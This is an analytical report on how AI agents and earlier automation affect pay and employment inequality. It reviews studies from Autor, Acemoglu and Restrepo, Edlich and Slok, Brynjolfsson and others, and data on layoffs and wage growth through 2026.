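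The same agent can also have different effects in different countries. Where people are more knowledgeable or communicate more easily, a worker needs more knowledge to be a solver. An agent might therefore count as basic in the United States and lower pay at the bottom there, but count as advanced in a poorer country and raise pay at the bottom.

That prediction depends on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that there is always more work to do. A call centre receives a limited number of queries, and if an agent answers most of them, workers who lose their jobs there benefit little from its advice.

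## What did earlier automation do to pay?

Models like Ide and Talamàs's depend on assumptions about which tasks machines take over and where displaced workers go. Economists can check these assumptions against the effects of computers and robots, which have been taking over office and factory tasks for decades. In the United States, workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost the most tasks.

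### Computers and routine work

In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out which tasks computers could take over from workers. A programmer has to write down every step in advance, so an ordinary program can do a task only if someone can state its rules. Economists call such tasks routine. They include adding up invoices and welding the same seam on every car, but not persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room, where things lie in different places every day.

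Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 2018. Routine tasks fell from 50% to 32% of the tasks listed. They made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared and a sixth of the new ones.

Many routine tasks belonged to factory and office jobs near the middle of the pay scale, so automating them shifted employment towards low-paid and high-paid jobs. Autor and David Dorn described the growth of low-paid service jobs in the United States, and Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found a similar pattern in Western Europe. The table shows American figures for eight occupational groups, with pay adjusted for inflation. The 2018 shares and the pay changes are approximate because they come from Autor and Thompson's rounded averages per decade.

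| Occupational group | Hourly pay, 1980 | Change in pay by 2018 | Share of employment, 1980 | Share of employment, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $22.20 | +41% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| Professionals | $20.30 | +30% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Construction workers and mechanics | $18.40 | +4% | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Production workers | $15.60 | 0% | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| Clerical workers | $13.90 | +16% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
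| Cleaning and protective services | $11.50 | +12% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Health aides | $10.30 | +21% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Personal services | $9.20 | +16% | 4.3% | 6.7% |

Production and clerical workers fell from a third of employment to about a fifth. Managers and professionals gained most of that share, and the three service groups at the bottom gained some of it. Computers were only part of the cause, because imports also closed many factories.

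### Did pay polarise too?

Production workers' pay fell behind pay in both lower-paid and higher-paid jobs, as you would expect if employers needed fewer people in middle-paid jobs. But clerical pay rose about as much as pay in personal services, even though clerical work lost nearly a quarter of its share of employment.

One possible reason is that software mostly replaced the lower-paid clerks, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

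Pay in the service jobs rose by 12% to 21% over 38 years, even as these jobs grew from about 9% to 14% of employment. Displaced workers crowding into this low-paid work therefore didn't push pay down in absolute terms, presumably because demand for services grew as well. They may still have slowed pay growth, since average pay across all occupations rose by about 26%. Autor and Thompson cite earlier results from Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that people who lost routine work mainly pushed down the pay of less educated workers.

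The ratios show a similar pattern, with the bottom keeping up with the middle while the top pulled away. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile was flat or falling for 30 years after 1987, according to *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, a critique from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank with ties to trade unions. A squeeze on the middle would have roughly that effect. But EPI also points to several studies that found no polarisation of jobs after 1999, a period in which the gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew faster than before. If computers were driving that gap by making graduates more valuable, graduates' pay advantage over people with only a high school education should have grown too, but it hardly did between 2000 and 2019.

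The evidence for polarisation is therefore much better for jobs than for pay, and better for the 1980s and 1990s than for later years.

### How much inequality did automation cause?

The largest estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) attributes to automation 50% to 70% of the differences in pay growth between groups of American workers since 1980. Their later paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), uses nearly the same method and attributes 52% of the rise in inequality between groups to automation.

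They divide workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. Nobody recorded which tasks each group lost to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it by multiplying three numbers for each industry and adding up the results:

share of the group working in the industry × how far the group specialises in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation

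For example, suppose 40% of a group makes cars, and those workers are 1.5 times as likely as the average car worker to have a routine job. Automation has cut the labour share in car-making by 20%, and the rest of the group work in industries where nothing has changed. The group has lost 0.4 × 1.5 × 20% = 12% of its tasks, before some adjustments.

By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks between 1980 and 2016, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its pay fell by about 20% relative to theirs, after allowing for education, sex and the decline of manufacturing. The 52% figure comes from a model that adds indirect effects, such as displaced workers competing for other groups' tasks.

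The method assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry they did so at the same rate for every group of workers. The labour share is also an indirect measure of automation. Robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, the three kinds of technology that Acemoglu and Restrepo count, explain about half of the differences between industries in how far the labour share fell.

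The 52% also covers only gaps between the groups' average pay. It leaves out differences within a group, where one 45-year-old man with a high school education can earn twice as much as another. EPI reports that about 60% of the rise in wage inequality occurred among people with the same level of education. The 500 groups are narrower than education levels, so gaps between them capture more of the rise. If half of the rise was between the groups, automation would account for about a quarter of the total.

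### Unions, minimum wages and timing

Critics from different camps think automation gets too much of the blame for wage inequality. ITIF (2021), a pro-technology think tank, points out that the wage gap began to widen around 1981, when unions were weakening, the minimum wage was stagnating and low-skilled immigration was rising. It says automation was faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality fell, and that slow productivity growth after 1981 is hard to reconcile with a wave of automation. EPI makes the same comparison with the 1950s and 1960s, and adds that neither automation nor education explains why pay grew so fast for the top 1%.

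The point about the top 1% is strong, because the loss of routine tasks among less educated workers doesn't explain why pay rose faster for executives and financiers than for other graduates. The comparison with the 1950s is weaker. In the task model, automation hurts workers when new tasks don't make up for the ones they lose, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier work found that new tasks roughly made up for lost ones in the decades after the war but not after the 1980s. The 2022 paper also tested whether weaker unions could explain its result and found that they played no major role. But unions lost members in many of the same factories that bought robots, so it is hard to be confident about how much each contributed.

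The 2025 paper suggests that firms may have automated work to avoid paying high wages, even where the machines were hardly more efficient than people. This could explain the puzzle about productivity.

### Replacing workers who earn a premium

Some employers pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or to keep people from leaving. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose two men left school at 18. One welds in a car plant for $28 an hour. The other drives a forklift in a warehouse for $18 an hour, which is the most the welder could earn elsewhere. A robot can do the welding for $22 an hour.

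The plant saves $6 an hour by buying the robot, and the welder takes a job at the warehouse. The two men now earn the same, but their average pay has fallen from $23 an hour to $18. An engineer on $46 used to earn twice their average and now earns 2.6 times their average. Automation has narrowed the pay gap among less educated men while leaving them further behind the engineer.

In American data, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that for every 10% of tasks a group lost to automation, pay fell by about 16% in roughly the lower two-fifths of the group and by 25% to 30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles. These are percentiles within the group, so a man at the 80th percentile of men without a high school diploma earns far less than someone at the 80th percentile of all workers.

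High pay could reflect skill or unpleasant work rather than a premium over what workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore looked at how much pay the same people lost after being laid off, and at how often people quit, since workers rarely leave jobs that pay a premium. They also adjusted for working conditions, using a survey from 1977. All of these checks suggest that automation pushed people out of jobs with a premium, which averaged about 35%.

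These lost premiums account for 10 of the 52 percentage points, and the ordinary loss of demand for workers accounts for the other 42. In the paper, the targeting of premiums therefore explains a fifth of automation's contribution, or a tenth of the rise in inequality between groups. An MIT News article overstates this share as "about one-fifth of the overall growth in income inequality."

The car plant example also shows why automation might hardly raise productivity. The robot costs $22 an hour and frees a man whose work in the warehouse is worth $18, so the economy loses $4 an hour even as the plant's profits rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that losses of this kind offset 60% to 90% of the gain.

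If firms use AI agents in the same way, the lowest-paid people in an exposed occupation won't be the first to lose their jobs. American customer service representatives earn less in the industry that includes outsourced call centres than they do across all industries. Some of that difference may reflect harder work in the better-paid jobs, but a bank with its own well-paid phone staff has more to gain from an agent than an outsourcing company does.

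### Bookkeepers and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's study is probably the closest historical test for AI agents, because it examines the tasks that remain in a job after machines take over others. Their main example is two clerical occupations that lost routine tasks to computers.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
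| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980, the inventory clerks earned slightly more. By 2018, the bookkeepers earned 46% more than they did.

Automation mostly took over bookkeepers' simple tasks, such as recording transactions. They still had to work out why the accounts were wrong and what to do about it, which takes training, so fewer people could do the job and it paid better. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories. They were left with counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

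Taxi driving changed in the same way as inventory work. Drivers needed detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation supplied it. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers".

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in each occupation's task descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the job. A word like "conduit" is rare in ordinary school reading and appears mostly in one field, so a task whose description uses it probably takes specialised knowledge. The measure works reasonably well, since occupations that score higher pay more, but it underrates managers, whose tasks are described in vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

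They then compared changes in expertise and in the number of tasks with changes in pay and employment. In the table, expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which measures how much occupations typically differ in expertise.

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining work requires more expertise | +1.8% | −5% |
| The number of tasks grows by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

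Losing tasks therefore hurts both pay and employment, but the kind of task lost has a separate effect. An occupation that loses simple tasks can end up with higher pay and far fewer workers.

Changes in expertise alone explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so most of the change in pay for the two kinds of clerk probably had other causes. Autor and Thompson also can't say how much of the change came from paying the same people differently and how much from different people doing the work. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

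Bookkeepers' average pay rose, but about half a million bookkeeping jobs disappeared, and the average covers only the people who still had one. Some of those who left may have gone into stock work, where employers were hiring but pay was lower.

In customer service, the effect depends on what the AI does. An assistant that suggests answers supplies expertise, as satellite navigation did for drivers, and lets less experienced people do the job. An agent that resolves simple queries leaves the difficult ones to people, which would mean fewer, better-paid representatives.

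### The narrowing after 2020

American pay became much more equal shortly before AI agents arrived. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, trace the change to a shortage of workers after the height of the pandemic rather than to technology. Employers had to compete for staff, and young people without a degree moved from lower-paying employers to higher-paying ones. The pay gains were concentrated among those who switched. Low-paid workers' wages grew faster in states with tighter labour markets.

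Autor and colleagues calculated that this compression reversed about a third of the rise in the 90/10 gap over the previous four decades. The November 2023 revision of *The Unexpected Compression* puts the share at nearly 40%. No one has published an estimate attributing a compression that large and that fast to any technology.

Dube reports in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the narrowing in wages remained in November 2025. Adjusting for workers' age, education and sex makes the narrowing larger, so it isn't caused by low-paid people dropping out of the figures. But after inflation, pay at the 10th percentile grew little during 2025.

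Pay at the bottom rose most between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The narrower pay gap in 2025 than in 2019 is therefore not good evidence that AI helped low-paid workers catch up, even though AI spread over the same period. Dube expects the lowest-paid workers' gains to be the most vulnerable if hiring slows. In a recession, it will be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame agents for losses that a weak labour market would have caused anyway.

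### AI before ChatGPT

Earlier kinds of AI seem to have had little effect on the pay gap. The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* found no sign that AI changed the gap between high- and low-wage occupations from 2014 to 2018. It found some indication that pay was more equal within occupations more exposed to AI.

The first result is weak evidence about agents, because AI in those years mostly made predictions or recognised images. The second fits the call centre experiments, in which an AI assistant helped the weakest workers most. But pay within an occupation also becomes more equal if its best-paid workers lose their advantage, as the welder did, and the OECD's summary doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

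### How AI agents differ from earlier machines

Computers left bookkeepers with the problems that nobody could reduce to rules. An agent doesn't need a programmer to state the rules, so it may be able to both record the transactions and work out why an account doesn't balance. In that case, the bookkeepers who kept their jobs when computers arrived could lose them.

In Autor and Thompson's model, every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. That didn't fit telephone operators and three groups of machine operators, where most jobs disappeared, and some of the employment results are clear only when these four occupations are left out. The analysis of routine work also excludes typists and bank tellers, because all their tasks were routine and so there were no remaining tasks whose expertise could be calculated. If agents can do nearly all of a data entry keyer's tasks, what happened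 to telephone operators is a better guide to the future of keyers than what happened to bookkeepers.

AI agents also affect higher-paid work than earlier automation did. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate depends on automation having mostly spared people with advanced degrees. Today they are heavily overrepresented in the occupations with the highest observed exposure to AI. The same method applied to AI agents could therefore show a narrower gap between groups, even if agents displaced just as many workers.

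The productivity record may also be a poor guide, because very cheap agents should raise output more than past automation did. The robot in the car plant cost $22 an hour and replaced work that paid $28, so it was worth buying only because the welder earned a premium. If an agent does an hour's work for $4 and frees someone who can produce $18 worth elsewhere, the economy gains $14, and the employer would have replaced that person even if they earned no premium.

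How fast jobs disappear may matter most to the people affected. Bookkeeping lost about 1% of its jobs a year between 1980 and 2018, slowly enough that employers could manage the decline largely by not replacing people who retired. The United States lost 4.8% of its customer service jobs in the year to May 2025, though some of that work may have moved abroad. At that rate, bookkeeping's 38-year decline would have taken about eight years.

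## What do pay and jobs data since 2022 show?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. There is much less evidence that AI has lowered pay, including for low-paid workers. Most of the data come from years when people used chatbots rather than agents.

Five studies provide most of the evidence. Edlich and Slok found that pay fell behind in exposed occupations, most of all in low-paid ones. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no overall effect on pay in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Dodini and Smith, also at the Dallas Fed, found a drop in job advertisements. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of Danish workers to official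 earnings records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Average pay and job counts in 321 US occupations, 2015–2025 | More and less exposed occupations | Real pay 6.7% lower, no clear effect on jobs |
| Davis | Average pay in 205 US occupations since late 2022 | More and less exposed occupations | No overall effect on pay growth |
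| Dodini and Smith | Online job advertisements, mainly in Texas | More and less exposed occupations in the same industry | About 8% fewer advertisements for 10 points more exposure |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records of 3.5–5 million US employees to June 2026 | People aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment 19% lower, little difference in base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish earnings records to December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users | Average effects on earnings and hours of less than 2% |

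### The Apollo estimate

Edlich and Slok's result bears most directly on inequality, because they report the largest losses among low earners. They used difference-in-differences, comparing pay in 2015–2022 with pay in 2023–2025:

log(real pay) = occupation + year + β × exposure × after

Here "after" is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. The occupation term accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as programmers earning more than clerks, and the year term accounts for changes that affect every occupation. β is the extra change in pay associated with exposure. The next table gives Edlich and Slok's results for occupations grouped by average pay before 2023. The pay figures are changes in logarithms, which they read as percentages. The employment figures are true percentages, converted from logarithms.

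| Occupations | Real pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.7% | −6% (not significant) |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% | 0% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | −5.7% (not significant) | −41% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% (weakly significant) | +7% (not significant) |
| Highest-paid quarter | −2.8% (not significant) | −8% (not significant) |

Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. That fits the first row but not the second quarter, where the estimated job loss is very large and the pay loss could be due to chance. They also estimate a 27% fall in employment in exposed service jobs. It is hard to believe that AI caused losses this large, so a few unusual occupations probably drive the results for the smaller groups.

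Edlich and Slok describe their main result as wage growth that is 6.7 percentage points slower, but their equation measures the level of pay. Suppose a customer service representative would have earned $22.40 an hour without AI. If pay is 6.7% lower, the representative earns $20.90. If pay instead grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly every year for three years, the representative would earn about $18, nearly a fifth less. News articles that repeat the phrase, such as *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026), therefore make the loss sound larger than Edlich and Slok estimated.

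Even the 6.7% is probably too high for exposed workers. Edlich and Slok say they compare the 11 occupations that score at least 50% for exposure with all the others. But they also report an estimate for blue-collar work, which that comparison couldn't produce because none of the 11 is a blue-collar job. Their main equation therefore probably uses the exposure score itself. If so, 6.7% is the difference in pay between an occupation that scores 100% and one that scores zero. The 11 occupations average 63% and the rest about 15%, so pay in the exposed group would be only about 3% lower.

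That would also explain an oddity in their checks. The loss of pay is 1.9% when they count occupations scoring at least 40% as exposed, and 1.7% and not statistically significant when the cut-off is 60%. Edlich and Slok write that their main estimate lies between these two figures, but it is more than three times as large as either.

Edlich and Slok's most alarming figure is a 24.3% loss for service workers. The only service job among the 11 is medical transcriptionist, a person who types up doctors' recordings, so the figure is weak evidence about waiters or childcare workers. Edlich and Slok advise caution about this number because the group is small.

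Exposed occupations may also have been falling behind before ChatGPT. The equation compares averages over two long periods whose midpoints are five and a half years apart, so if pay in an occupation had slipped by 1% a year relative to others since 2015, the equation would show a loss of about 5.5% even if nothing had changed in 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9% across the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of only 1.3 points.

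### Were low-paid clerks losing, or were cooks gaining?

The pandemic recovery is a serious rival explanation for the result in the lowest-paid quarter. Restaurants, hotels and shops raised pay quickly to attract scarce staff, whose work AI can do little of. According to the Cleveland Fed (2026), annual pay growth in the lower half of the wage distribution exceeded 7% in late 2022 and early 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Low-paid workers in jobs exposed to AI could therefore have fallen behind other low-paid workers even if AI had no effect on their pay.

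The occupation figures in Edlich and Slok's appendix fit this explanation. The table shows changes between 2022 and 2024, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Real pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 70% | +2.6% | −5.3% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Office clerks | 45% | +3.0% | −0.3% |
| Hotel desk clerks | 17% | +6.8% | +7.5% |
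| Cashiers | 8% | +3.1% | −4.5% |
| Restaurant hosts | 7% | +5.1% | +6.7% |
| Childcare workers | 1% | +4.4% | +13.2% |

Pay rose faster than inflation in all seven occupations. In the two most exposed to AI, it rose less than it did for hotel and restaurant workers but about as much as it did for cashiers. The jobs figures look worse for these two occupations, though cashiers lost jobs at nearly the same rate as customer service representatives. So if AI was already hurting low-paid office workers in these years, it more likely reduced the number of jobs than held down hourly pay.

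### Does AI raise the value of experience?

Davis plotted pay growth since late 2022 against AI exposure for 205 occupations and got an almost flat line. To test whether the effect depends on how much an occupation rewards experience, he calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers earn more than beginners. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners, and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

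| Experience premium | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure on annual pay growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points (not significant) |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 points |

Davis's explanation is that AI reproduces what people can learn from a textbook better than what they learn on the job. New credit analysts have mostly textbook knowledge, so AI competes with them. With AI, senior analysts finish the textbook work faster and have more time for judging borderline cases. In jobs with little to learn, AI can replace experienced workers as easily as beginners.

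This would widen inequality, because the occupations that reward experience most tend to pay well, but the effect is small. The 11 occupations in Apollo's exposed group lie about three standard deviations above the average on Apollo's exposure measure. At that distance, Davis's estimate for a job with no experience premium implies a loss of 0.84 percentage points a year, or about 2.5% over three years. This is close to the 3% that Edlich and Slok's figures probably imply, but the comparison is rough because Davis measures exposure differently. His estimate for jobs with no premium is also partly an extrapolation, since exposed occupations usually have higher premiums.

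*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses hourly wages from a national survey to compare pay before and after ChatGPT. Without adjusting for inflation, typical pay rose by 28% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, from about $31 to $40 an hour, and by 24% in the least exposed quarter, from about $16 to $20. The relative gap between the two groups therefore barely changed. Before ChatGPT, 71% of workers in the most exposed group had a degree, against 9% in the least exposed group, so this is largely a comparison between graduates and non-graduates. For a worker with 16 years of schooling, the study's five estimates of exposure's effect on pay are all negative, but only two are statistically significant.

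*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found far larger losses. It measured how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were to AI in 2018, and estimates that one standard deviation more exposure lowered wages by 17.5% in 2023. Chatbots seem unlikely to have had so large an effect within a year of ChatGPT's release. Labour supply also surged in the most exposed areas at the same time, which could have pushed pay down by itself.

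### Fewer jobs for young people

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the clearest sign of a change in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

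Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Layoffs can't explain it, because young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Young people's employment also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of handing tasks over, and showed no clear relationship with working through tasks together. If clients and employers move from chatbots to agents, more of their AI use will be handing tasks over.

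The payroll data provide limited evidence about low-paid workers because the main results leave out part-timers, the sample has too few shops and restaurants, and many exposed occupations employ mainly graduates. The best evidence comes from occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In these occupations, employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap affected workers up to age 30, not only the youngest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. That agrees with Davis's finding about jobs where there is little to learn, and it suggests poor prospects for clerks.

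### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all of the gap. They rule out some other explanations fairly well. The gap is much the same when they exclude technology firms or computer jobs, and when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces that gap to 9 points. In a second sample, it reduces the gap to 6 points, which is no longer statistically significant. This adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's effect if graduates are struggling because AI does the kind of work they learned at university. But if they are struggling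 for another reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the lower figures are closer to the truth.

The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020 because people could do many of them from home. Their lead over other jobs grew by 13 points by the middle of that year and has since shrunk by 30. The first 13 points of the decline reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. The other 17 points came later, so a return to normal can't explain them.

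Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2% in the payroll data but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a national survey, where it could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that later results from another national survey are compatible with a gap as large as the one in the payroll data.

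Other American studies also have conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI up to 2024, and by Tucker, who found less hiring of young people in exposed industries. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before ChatGPT.

Job advertisements provide some further evidence that AI has affected hiring. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump in technology alone couldn't explain their result. A share of AI-automated tasks 10 percentage points higher was associated with 5% fewer advertisements by the end of 2023 and 8% fewer by early 2025. That is a large difference in share, since the average is only about 4%. They estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Their data underrepresent advertisements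 for cleaning and personal services, so the estimate is weak evidence about the lowest-paid physical work.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who actually uses AI, which the American studies lack. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and office clerical work. They then compared the earnings of workers who had started using chatbots with those of similar workers who hadn't.

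A study of Danish workers found that chatbots had no effect on earnings, hours or hourly pay, and its estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. It also found no effect among daily users or people who said that chatbots made them more productive. Most Danish workers in the occupations studied negotiate pay every year, so employers had chances to adjust it.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots had directly replaced young workers, the workplaces that encouraged their use should have reduced hiring most. The Danish finding is the strongest evidence against the view that AI caused the early part of the American decline.

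However, the comparison misses effects that users and non-users share. Suppose chatbots make clerical skills less scarce and every employer in a city starts to offer clerks 3% less. A clerk who uses a chatbot and one who doesn't both lose 3%, so comparing them shows no effect. The comparison could also miss the effect of a firm that stops hiring because it expects to use AI next year. The records end in December 2024, before most companies had agents that could handle a customer's query without a person.

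One Danish result supports the hopeful view that AI helps people move up. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, most often into IT support or office work, which they could enter without formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. These users were too few to change the average, and people who seek out new tools may be more ambitious to begin with.

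### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 cuts, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to a Chinese news report on the same figures (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or about one for every 1,100 American jobs, up 160% from a year earlier.

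Total announced job cuts fell by 41% over the same 11 months, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Either AI is replacing more workers while other reasons for layoffs fade, or companies now blame AI for cuts they would once have explained differently. Citing automation may impress investors more than admitting to falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) casts doubt on whether the labour data support the companies' explanations.

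These counts don't record what the affected people earn. In November, consumer goods makers announced the most cuts, and insurers were also among the top five industries, so the affected jobs are no longer mainly in technology. Some of the announced cuts will take years. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its supply chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation, which could include robots as well as software. Layoff counts also leave out hiring freezes, which were far more common than forced cuts among the customer service departments that Gartner surveyed.

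### How many businesses use AI?

Dodini and Smith report that two-thirds of the Texas firms in a May 2026 Dallas Fed survey said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. A firm may count as a user even if only a few employees ask a chatbot for help with emails, so this figure doesn't measure how much work AI does.

In the Danish survey, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work where employers didn't encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, but only 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

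AI use also differs between occupations in ways that exposure scores don't predict. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers by Alexander Bick and colleagues, which found that only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, although a standard exposure score predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes made them cautious. Medical secretaries are one of the three largest occupations among workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to find other work, so slow adoption may be delaying the harm to them.

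### Pay growth at the bottom and the top

Low-paid workers' pay is no longer catching up with that of higher-paid workers. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) uses a government survey to measure the median change in the same people's hourly pay over 12 months. That median was 4.1% in August 2026. According to Fortune (2025), pay growth slowed from 5.5% in 2023 to 4.5% in late 2025 for the highest-paid quarter of workers, and from 7.5% in 2022 to about 3.5% for the lowest-paid quarter.

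The latest figure for annual wage growth among the lowest-paid quarter of workers is 3.6%, for April 2026, according to *Labor Market* by American Default, a website that republishes the Atlanta Fed's data. Inflation was 3.8% in October, so a raise of that size no longer keeps up with prices.

A gap of one percentage point in annual pay growth widens inequality slowly. If pay grew by 4.5% a year at the 90th percentile and 3.5% at the 10th, the American 90/10 ratio would rise from 4.6 to about 5.1 in ten years. However, the tracker doesn't directly measure changes in that ratio, because it follows individuals, whose raises include promotions.

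AI agents are unlikely to be the main cause of the reversal, since most of the lowest-paid quarter of workers do physical or face-to-face work. The timing is also evidence against it. This group's wage growth had already slowed to 3.6% by August 2025, according to FRED's *12-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Median Hourly Wage Growth* (2025). It was still 3.6% in April 2026, although agents had become much more capable in the months between.

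Revelio Labs' *The Wage Divide is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* (2025) uses job advertisements to argue the opposite. Between January 2023 and late 2025, advertised pay rose by more than 30% in the top quarter but only about 10% in the bottom quarter. Advertisements for jobs paying $30,000 a year or less fell by over half, while those for jobs above $100,000 grew by about 150% in two years. Among low-paid occupations, pay grew most slowly where AI adoption was highest, a relationship that was much weaker among high-paid occupations.

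Some of this comes from the way Revelio Labs sorts the advertisements. A full-time job at $14 an hour pays $29,120 a year. After a 10% raise it pays $32,032 and no longer counts as low-paid, although the job is the same. The growth in high-paid advertisements has the same problem, because raises also move jobs into that group. The 30% rise at the top is also larger than the raises people received, which were 4.5% to 5.5% a year, or about 15% over three years. A correlation between occupations can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that slowed pay after the pandemic in jobs such as warehouse work.

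Government survey data can also exaggerate gains at the top. To protect privacy, the survey doesn't publish exact figures for very high earners. The Chicago Fed found that when the survey changed its method in 2023, the recorded average for these earners jumped from $2,885 a week to more than $9,000. This change alone sharply raised measured average pay in the top quarter. The Atlanta Fed avoids this problem by discarding the affected records, but its tracker therefore misses the highest earners.

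### Why a slack job market hurts low earners first

When employers hire less, low-paid workers lose their main way of getting raises, a better offer from another employer. Suppose a cook earns $16 an hour and a restaurant across the street offers $17.50. The cook's employer has to match the offer or find a replacement. If the other restaurant isn't hiring, the cook stays on $16. An experienced engineer depends less on such offers. Replacing her could take months, so her employer has reason to give her a raise before she looks elsewhere.

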